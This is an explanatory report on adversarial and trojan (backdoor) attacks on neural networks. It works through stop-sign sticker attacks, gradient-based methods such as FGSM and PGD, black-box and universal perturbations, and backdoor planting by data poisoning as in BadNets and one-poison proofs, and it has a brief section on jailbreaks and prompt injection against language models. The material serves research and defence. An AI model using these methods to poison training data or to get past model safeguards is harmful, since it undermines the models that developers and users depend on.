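# Trojan attacks and adversarial attacks on neural networks: when the attacker acts and what the attacker controls

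## Weights, inputs and the life of a model

Adversarial attacks and trojan attacks are both ways to deliberately make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated both on stop signs in 2017. In each case, a sticker made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the stickers worked for different reasons.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a trained classifier without changing it. They computed a pattern of black and white patches that would make this particular classifier misread a stop sign, printed it, and stuck it on a real one. They then drove towards the sign with a smartphone camera mounted on the car. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled.

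Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier on pictures in which a stop sign with a yellow square on it was labeled "speed limit". When they then stuck a plain yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the classifier labeled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence. They also trained versions that responded to a small picture of a bomb or of a flower, so they could choose the sticker.

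A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answer to any input. An adversarial attack changes only the input, because the attacker cannot change the weights. A trojan attack changes the network so that a trigger (a pattern, phrase or condition) produces behaviour the attacker chose, while the network handles other inputs normally. Many papers call adversarial attacks "evasion" and trojan attacks "backdoor attacks". According to *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on black-box backdoors, attackers usually plant a trojan by poisoning the training data or by directly manipulating the weights or the architecture, which is the layout of the network's layers.

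### One loss, two gradients

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds biases (which also count as weights here), applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the results on.

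Training sets θ. The developer collects examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and chooses a loss L(θ, x, y): a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training then looks for the θ that makes the total loss over all the examples as small as possible. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, and in its most general form the problem is NP-hard, so developers improve θ in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. They then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

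θ ← θ − (step size) × ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Inference is running the trained network on an input to get an answer. By then θ is normally fixed, and only x changes between uses.

The loss depends on x as well as on θ, though, so it has a second gradient, ∇x L(θ, x, y), with one entry per pixel. The procedure that computes the first gradient, backpropagation, computes this one too. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, write the two uses as a pair of optimisation problems:

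training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y)

adversarial attack: hold θ fixed and choose δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the input. The attacker must choose it from an allowed set, such as changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Without such a limit the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of something else.

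An adversarial attack uses the gradient with respect to the input. An attacker who cannot see the weights cannot compute that gradient, and has to estimate it from the model's outputs or use the gradient of a similar model. A trojan attack that works by data poisoning (inserting or altering training examples to change what the network learns) uses the gradient with respect to the weights indirectly, because the attacker supplies the examples and the developer's training procedure adjusts the weights to fit them. Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the weights directly, may involve no gradient at all. Gu and colleagues also consider an attacker who sets the weights by hand.

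The relation between the two gradients is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by one weight and adds up the results to get a score s. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this case to explain why adversarial examples (inputs altered, often slightly, so that a network gets them wrong) exist at all. Let y be +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−ys)). Write p for the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Then, for the i-th pixel and its weight:

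∂L/∂wᵢ = −y · p · xᵢ

∂L/∂xᵢ = −y · p · wᵢ

A weight's effect on the loss is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, and a pixel's effect is proportional to its weight. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the gradient of its weight is always 0, so the weight never changes during training. If a weight is 0, changing its pixel doesn't affect the loss.

### The stages of a model's life

A model passes through roughly six stages, and different people have their hands on it at each one.

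1. Data collection. The developer gathers examples, often from strangers. Volunteers contribute to some public datasets, and others come straight off the web: OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had interacted with.
2. Training. The developer fixes an architecture and runs the procedure above until the loss stops falling usefully. Many developers rent the computers or hand the whole job to another company. Gu and colleagues noticed that two days before a big conference deadline in 2017 the price of one type of Amazon machine had reached its ceiling of $144 an hour.
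3. Fine-tuning. Someone, often a different person, takes a trained model and trains it a little more on a new task. This is much cheaper than starting again. A network for American road signs can become one for Swedish signs by retraining only its last few layers.
4. Storage and distribution. The weights sit in a file, called a checkpoint, which people copy, upload to public repositories and download.
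5. Deployment on hardware. The operator loads the checkpoint into the memory of a server, a phone or a car. From here on the weights are bits in a physical chip.
6. Inference. Inputs arrive and answers go out. In the case of a road sign, anyone who can reach the sign can affect the input.

Testing happens between these stages, whenever somebody wants to know whether the model is good enough to pass on.

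Other taxonomies divide the sequence differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, uses two stages, training and deployment. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses five, including a "post-training" stage for changes to the weights of a finished model. Coarser divisions better fit the usual summary that trojans happen at training time and adversarial attacks at test time. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) gives a careful version, in which adversarial attackers need some control over inference and none over training, while backdoor attackers have to modify some stage of training. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on trojans in traffic-sign recognition, also places the planting "during the training phase". However, the weights still exist for four stages after the main training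 run, and someone can change them in each.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can change and knows. Security engineers call the ability to change something write access and the ability to see it read access. An attacker can have either kind of access to the data, the code, the weights or the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture, but many papers use the term for attackers who know less. In this report, a white-box attacker sees the weights and a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, because the weights matter most for the two attacks covered here.

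The two stop-sign experiments have very different threat models. Eykholt and colleagues' attacker cannot control the car's computers and can alter only the surface of a road sign. The method needs the model's weights, however, so Eykholt and colleagues assume the attacker can read them. They defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker might reconstruct a close approximation of the model by reverse-engineering a vehicle, and that defenders should study the strongest attacker anyway.

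Gu and colleagues consider a customer who sends an architecture and some training data to an outside firm and gets weights back. A dishonest firm may add training examples with any labels it likes, alter the training settings, or write the weights itself. It may not change the architecture, since the customer would notice, and it cannot see the images that the customer has kept back for testing. The firm wants the model to reach the accuracy that the customer demands on those images, but to give any input with the trigger a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give. Someone must also add the trigger to the input, for example by putting a Post-it on a sign, so this attacker needs very limited access to the input as well.

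### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Papers on these attacks report two numbers, which correspond to the firm's two aims. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker wants.

An adversarial attack cannot affect clean accuracy because it does not change the network. A trojan attack can lower clean accuracy, and a trojan that lowered it too far would fail the customer's test. Gu and colleagues trained a network to respond to a yellow square. It averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and in the version that responded to the bomb it fell to 76.3%. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately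 might have become suspicious.

Attack success rate takes more care, because a classifier makes mistakes without any help. Eykholt and colleagues count an attacked image only if the classifier gets the same view of the clean sign right:

attack success rate = (views labelled correctly when clean and as the attacker wants when altered) ÷ (views labelled correctly when clean)

Trojans need a different comparison, in which an honestly trained network is given the same stickered images. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square, and that network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. Some of the errors on stickered signs would therefore have occurred without a trojan. That share is small here, since a second trojaned network, trained to give random wrong labels when the square was present, classified only 1.3% of the stickered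 images correctly.

Success rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. The 84.8% reported by Eykholt and colleagues is a share of video frames, cropped by hand so that the sign filled the picture as expected. When they cropped less carefully, the rate at which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label fell to about 70% on average. Attacking a car differs even more from attacking a single frame. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to make the car miss a sign. They designed the stickers on public models, as a black-box attacker would have to. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 showed no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is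 that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so a hiding sticker has to work whenever the car could detect the sign. Even so, an attack worked every time against certain functions.

The classifiers themselves are still vulnerable. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the 2017 sticker method on four newer classifiers trained on German road signs. Accuracy was between 96% and 99% on clean images and between 50% and 67% on images with the patches. They computed the patches on an older network, so the attack was not fitted to the classifiers it was tested on. Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, whether or not they are the ones an attacker would have picked, so these figures are not attack success rates in the strict sense.

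### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real networks have too many weights to follow individually, but a linear classifier with 101 of them shows most of what matters. Its input is a tiny image with 100 ordinary pixels, whose values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and one corner pixel, which is always 0 in real images. Fifty of the ordinary pixels have a weight of +0.1, the other fifty have −0.1, and the corner pixel has a weight of 0:

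score = 0.1 × (sum of the first fifty) − 0.1 × (sum of the second fifty) + 0 × corner

A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "speed-limit sign". The highest possible score is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which comes from an image in which the first fifty pixels are all 0.9 and the second fifty are all 0.1.

An image of a stop sign might average 0.56 over its first fifty pixels and 0.44 over its second fifty, for a score of 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. The classifier labels it correctly, with a probability of about 65% for "stop sign" under the logistic loss above, so p, the probability of the wrong label, is about 0.35. The two formulas then give both gradients. The gradient with respect to the input is about −0.035 for each of the first fifty pixels, +0.035 for each of the second fifty, and 0 for the corner. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.35 times each pixel's own value, so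 it varies from pixel to pixel and is again 0 for the corner.

The corner pixel has a precedent. Before Gu and colleagues turned to road signs, they worked with handwritten digits and checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every untampered image. In the small classifier, a corner weight that starts training at 0 stays at 0 however many real images the developer uses, because the pixel it multiplies is 0 in all of them.

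## Adversarial attacks: the weights are fixed and the input is changed

To make the small classifier label its stop sign a speed-limit sign, an attacker has to turn a score of 0.6 negative by changing only the pixels. The picture should still look like a stop sign, which limits how much each pixel can change.

For any network, this is an optimisation problem. Write t for the label the attacker wants and x′ for the altered input:

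hold θ fixed and choose x′ to minimise L(θ, x′, t), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance allowed. This formula describes a targeted attack. The earlier formula, which maximises the loss on the correct label y, describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as success. With only two labels, as in the small classifier, the two attacks are equivalent.

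Most work on images defines d as the largest change to any single pixel. An ε of 8/255 then lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other applications need other limits. A spammer can change only so many words before the message stops making sense, and someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add content but cannot easily remove any.

Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work from 1988 and to two 2004 papers on evading linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that a model would misclassify. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and coined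 the term "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, instead limited how much the input could change and pushed it as far into the wrong class as that limit allowed. They reasoned that a defender could catch an input that only just crossed the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. They assumed that the attacker could alter test data but not training data.

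### The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss on the correct label.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 where darkening it does, and 0 where the pixel has no effect.
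4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing a pixel by less than the limit doesn't help the attacker. If the network's score is linear in the pixels, no other change within the limit is more effective.

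The small classifier is linear, so the method is exact there. The gradient was negative for the first fifty pixels and positive for the second fifty, so with ε = 0.07 the attack darkens each of the first fifty by 0.07 and brightens each of the second fifty by 0.07, which moves every pixel against the sign of its weight. The averages go from 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.49 and 0.51:

score = 0.1 × (50 × 0.49) − 0.1 × (50 × 0.51) = 2.45 − 2.55 = −0.1

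The score has fallen by 0.7, which lowers the probability of "stop sign" from about 65% to about 47% and changes the answer to "speed-limit sign". Ordinary pixels lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so every altered pixel is still a valid brightness.

No single ordinary pixel could have done this. Turning one of the first fifty completely black, from 0.56 to 0, lowers the score by only 0.056. The attack works because a hundred small changes each lower the score by 0.007, for a total of 0.7. In general, if there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by ε × m × n. The limit ε does not depend on image size, so the total change grows with the number of pixels. A classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of the same size would need a shift of only 0.0007 per pixel, less than a fifth of one brightness step, to move the score by 0.7.

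Random changes of the same size do far less, because they mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided whether each of the hundred pixels went up or down by 0.07, the score would typically move by about 0.07, a tenth as much as in the attack. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in networks trained to read handwritten digits. Alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors.

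Lighting the corner pixel does nothing, because its weight is 0. The corner is useful only to someone who can change that weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of that size is a large change, but the digits stay readable because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank. The researchers also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep classifier of photographs, on an example image with an ε of only 0.007. GoogLeNet takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, so there are many more small changes to add up.

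### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the direction that was best at the original image may be a poor one partway through the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

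1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

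xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α × sign(∇x L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

On the small classifier, PGD with steps of 0.02 would shift the pixels by a total of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 after the first three steps. The fourth step would take the shift to 0.08, and the projection would bring it back to 0.07, where it would stay. The fast method gives the same result because a linear score has the same gradient signs everywhere.

A search like this could get stuck at a poor answer when a much better one lies elsewhere within the limit. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The results support this conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated better answers could exist.

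The need for many steps bears on why deep networks have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the networks' linear behaviour, using the argument above that small changes add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, although the explanation predicts that they should share one. The network was also markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The argument still holds for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it is at best part of the explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, that classifiers rely on image features that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human viewer.

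### Attacking without the weights

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient that both methods need, and how hard this is depends on what the model returns.

If a model returns a probability for each label, an attacker can work out a pixel's gradient by changing that pixel slightly and measuring how the probability changes. For the small classifier, one query on the original image and one for each of the 101 pixels would reveal every weight exactly. A photograph has far too many pixels for this, so practical score-based attacks estimate the gradient from fewer, better-chosen queries.

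Other models return only the label, which is still enough for an attack. Suppose the attacker has adjusted an image until the small classifier is on the edge of changing its answer. Brightening one pixel slightly will then either flip the label or not, which reveals the sign of that pixel's weight, and the fast gradient sign method needs only the signs. Published label-only attacks on deep networks also work along the boundary between two labels. One of the earliest, the Boundary Attack, moves randomly along this boundary and rejects any step after which the model no longer gives the wrong label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

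An attacker can also avoid most or all queries to the target by training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of its weights, and using the resulting inputs on the target. Researchers call this transfer. In a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data, ideally labels it by querying the target, and trains a substitute classifier on it. Transfer works because separately trained networks make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found shared mistakes even between networks trained on entirely different images.

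Transfer is much less reliable than a direct attack, though. In one pair of digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, the first network misclassified all of the adversarial examples made to attack it, and the second misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in the second network, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain its errors on the adversarial examples. The poor results of sticker attacks on commercial cars fit this pattern.

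### One change for many inputs

In the small classifier, the attacker can reuse one change instead of computing a new one for each image, because the gradient has the same signs for every stop sign. The same pattern of 0.07 shifts lowers every image's score by 0.7, so it works on any stop sign that scores below 0.7.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one pattern can change a deep network's labels for most images. There is less reason to expect this of deep networks, because their gradients differ from image to image. The researchers went through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and projected the pattern back within the limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255. They then added the finished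 pattern to 50,000 other photographs.

They report a fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Unlike attack success rate as defined earlier, it includes images that the network had already labelled wrongly. The table gives the fooling rate for six networks, first with a pattern computed on the network itself and then with the pattern computed on VGG-19.

| Network | Own pattern | VGG-19's pattern |
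|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The attacker needs little data. A pattern computed from 500 photographs changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new photographs, even though the network distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object and at least half of them were missing from the 500. The altered images mostly received one of a few labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest take up large regions of the space of possible images. Once attackers have such a pattern, they can add it to a new image without using the network or computing anything further. The pattern then works much like a Trojan trigger, except that nobody trained the network to respond to it.

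### Text given to language models

The same definition applies to language models, with a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to write what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the user wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into a web page or email that the model will read for the user.

Searching for an adversarial input is harder with text than with images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can swap one token for another but cannot shift a token by a small amount such as 0.07. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that a small change in wording can also change the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, so the gradient is a poor guide. They report that one well-known automated attack takes 500 steps of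 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. People who write attacks by hand routinely do better than such programs against language models, but not against image models.

The distance limit also has a different purpose in jailbreaks. For a picture, it keeps the alteration hard to see. A user attempting a jailbreak has nobody to hide the text from, so the only limit may be the length of the prompt. Where a limit on the change does apply, the new prompt must keep the original meaning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word in typed characters. The two requests mean the same thing, so a robust model would treat them alike.

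### How robust models are now

For images, robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has tried to alter each one. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. Progress has been slow on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017, against the strongest attack they had at the time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 71% to 74%.

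*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack on the leaderboard was 75.28% in July 2026. That classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack succeeds on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adjusts the activation functions of an already trained network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best classifier gets 78.80% of unaltered images right and 62.12% under attack, with a tighter limit of 4/255. The best unprotected classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91% on unaltered ImageNet images, so robust classifiers are still less accurate when there is no attack.

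Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples). Their variant improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the leaderboard may slightly understate the latest methods. It can also overstate robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. RobustBench therefore excludes defences that rely on randomness at inference, since attackers who adapt to them have often broken them.

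A perfect score is probably impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered CIFAR-10 images and estimated that humans would get only about 90% of them right, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fitted. They also fitted curves to the results of classifiers of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computing developers used. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The prediction assumes no better training methods, and the human study was small, but the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is probably nearer 15 points than 25.

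Defences for language models have fared worse. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting the attack to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

### What the attacker depends on

An adversarial attack can succeed only if the network already gets some permitted input wrong. A clearer stop sign, averaging 0.6 over its first fifty pixels and 0.4 over its second fifty, scores 1.0 in the small classifier. The same 0.07 attack lowers the score to 0.3, so the network still classifies it as a stop sign, and no other changes within that limit would lower the score further. Because the attacker cannot change the weights, a successful attack would need a larger ε or a different image.

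The attacker therefore has to rely on whatever weaknesses training left in the model. There are usually many, but the developer can change them by retraining the model, without knowing that anyone was using them. An altered image that worked on the old weights may then fail, so the attacker has to search again or hope that the old image still works.

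## Trojan attacks: the weights are changed to respond to a trigger

An attacker who can change the weights, or influence how training sets them, can create a weakness instead of searching for one. Retraining on ordinary data also matters less to this attacker, because the weakness can be placed where such data has little effect, which in the small classifier is the corner pixel.

### The two conditions

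Gu and colleagues define a successful trojan from the point of view of the customer who sends out an architecture and gets weights back. Write θ* for the weights that an honest firm would have returned and θ′ for the weights that the dishonest firm does return. The trojan has to meet two conditions:

- Accuracy: f(x; θ′) gets at least a share a* of the validation images (the ones the customer kept back) right, where a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept.
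- Trigger: for every input x that carries the trigger, f(x; θ′) gives the label l(x), which the attacker chose and which differs from the label f(x; θ*) would give.

The customer might take a* from a contract, from knowledge of the field or from a simpler model trained in-house. The rule l can label every stop sign "speed limit" or give each kind of input its own wrong label. In a looser version of the attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label.

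The customer has fixed the architecture, so the firm must meet both conditions by choosing weights for the existing network. It cannot add a second network that looks for the trigger, or a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer when the trigger is found.

### A trojan in one weight

The small classifier can do both jobs because training left its corner weight at 0. Suppose the attacker changes that weight to −5 and leaves the other hundred alone:

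score = 0.1 × (sum of the first fifty) − 0.1 × (sum of the second fifty) − 5 × corner

Every real image has a dark corner, so the last term is −5 × 0 = 0 and the image's score does not change. The stop sign that scored 0.6 still scores 0.6. Clean accuracy is therefore the same, and the new classifier passes any validation test that the old one would have passed.

If someone raises the corner pixel to 1, the last term becomes −5. The stop sign then scores 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, and the probability of "stop sign" drops from about 65% to about 1%. This flips every stop sign, because no image can score more than 4 on its ordinary pixels, and subtracting 5 always leaves a negative score. The clearer stop sign with a score of 1.0, which the adversarial attack failed to flip, falls to −4.0. The trigger can also be dim, since the 0.6 sign flips once the corner pixel is above 0.12.

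This is model poisoning, and it required no data or gradient. It worked because the clean data did not determine the corner weight, so the attacker was free to use it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves two theorems about the same kind of freedom when the attacker works through the training data. They use memorisation capacity, which is roughly how many sets of irrelevant inputs a type of model can memorise while still classifying the real data correctly. A successful backdoor poisoning attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero.

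### Planting the same trojan through the data

Many attackers cannot change the weights directly but can contribute training examples. To change the corner weight, such an attacker takes a picture of a stop sign, brightens the corner, labels the picture "speed limit" and adds it to the training set.

Unlike a real image, this one gives the corner weight a nonzero gradient. The gradient is −y × p × (the pixel), where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Here the pixel is 1, and y is −1 because the attacker labeled the image "speed limit". Training treats that label as correct, so the wrong label is "stop sign", and p is about 0.65. The gradient is therefore about +0.65, and a step size of 0.1 moves the corner weight from 0 to about −0.065.

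The same step also changes the hundred ordinary weights. Each falls by 0.065 times its pixel, or about 0.036 for the first fifty and 0.028 for the second fifty. Together these changes affect the score much more than the change in the corner does. The score for the same stop sign without the stamp would fall from 0.6 to about −1.0, so a classifier trained only on stamped images would soon misread ordinary stop signs and fail the customer's test.

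The rest of the training set prevents this. Correctly labelled stop signs push the ordinary weights back, but their corners are dark, so the clean data doesn't reverse the change to the corner weight. Suppose the model trains on two copies of one picture, a stamped copy labelled "speed limit" and an unstamped copy labelled "stop sign". The hundred ordinary pixels are the same in both, so only the corner weight can make the model label them differently, and training keeps lowering it.

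If the clean images kept the ordinary weights fixed, eleven training steps on the stamped picture would take the corner weight to about −0.63 and flip the classifier's label for that picture. Reaching −5 would take more than 800 steps, because p shrinks as the classifier's output moves toward the attacker's label, and each step shrinks with it.

### How little poison is enough

A stranger-looking example, an image that is black except for a lit corner and is labeled "speed limit", leaves the ordinary weights unchanged because their pixels are all 0. The image's score is 0, so p is 0.5 and the corner weight moves to −0.05.

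Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, build on this idea to prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a trojan. Their attacker knows the training method, the number of training examples and limits on the size of the inputs and outputs, but has seen none of the data. The attacker picks a random direction in input space, which is likely to be nearly at right angles to all the real examples if there are enough dimensions. A large enough example in that direction then changes the weights in a way that training on the clean data cannot undo. The trigger adds a multiple of the same example to an input, large enough to outweigh the model's whole range of outputs, just as −5 outweighs the small classifier's maximum of 4. If the clean data does not vary in the chosen direction, as with the corner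 pixel, the poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one.

The proof is about whether the attack works, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender would spot the example. Their theorem for linear classifiers requires an example whose size grows with the training set, so the example could look very odd beside the real data, although much smaller ones worked in their experiments.

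An attacker can use fewer poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger. Suppose the small classifier had four dark corner pixels with weights of 0, and the attacker lit all four. One training step would move each weight by 0.065, and at inference all four pixels would lower the score, for four times the effect of one pixel. Lighting four pixels instead of one doubles the length of the change to the image, so if strength is measured by that length, the effect grows with the square of the strength.

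In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) show that, in linear models, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. They then analyse a single neuron that can also respond to the square of some feature of the input, assuming that training has aligned this feature with the trigger. The poisoned share needed then falls with the fourth power of the trigger's strength, so the same cut needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both models the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny when the share is small. The assumption about the feature is idealised, but when they trained every part of the neuron, the feature reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible alignment with the trigger. In experiments on three sets of small images and on synthetic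 data, neural networks that learned their own features also needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoned share tested.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues planted their trojans by poisoning the training data, first in a network that reads handwritten digits. A version trained on clean data got 99.5% of the digits right. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. In some cases they also had to change settings such as the step size for training to converge.

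They tried two labelling rules. Under the first, images of one digit with the trigger were labelled as another digit chosen by the attacker, and they tested all 90 pairs. With the one-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and sometimes it was lower. The network gave at most 0.09% of the triggered images a label other than the attacker's. Under the second rule, every digit with the trigger was labelled as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit and then give the wrong answer. It did this for more than 99% of triggered images, while its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network.

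This network's first layers are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters over the whole picture, so the network has no weight reserved for the corner. Some of these filters had come to respond specifically to the trigger. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the trigger more reliable but made the network slightly less reliable on clean images. Poisoning 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

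The road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American signs and a network that finds signs in a scene and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to training photographs, scaling each sticker to the size of the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They trained a separate network for each type of sticker.

| Sticker used as trigger | Average accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the sticker labelled "speed limit" |
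|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The photo of a Post-it on a real sign, described at the start of this report, tested the yellow-square network on an image from outside the dataset. The network had only seen squares added by software, but the real Post-it still triggered the trojan.

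The trojan was easier to find in the digit network than in the sign network, whose first-layer filters showed nothing unusual. The researchers suspect this is because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But in the sign network's last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when a sticker was present.

They then tested whether a trojan would survive retraining for a different task. They took a trojaned American network, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which come in five categories. An American network without the trojan, retrained the same way, got 72.7% of clean Swedish signs right, and 70.2% with the sticker. The trojaned network got 61.6% right with the sticker, but 74.9% of clean signs right, which would have made it look like the better choice.

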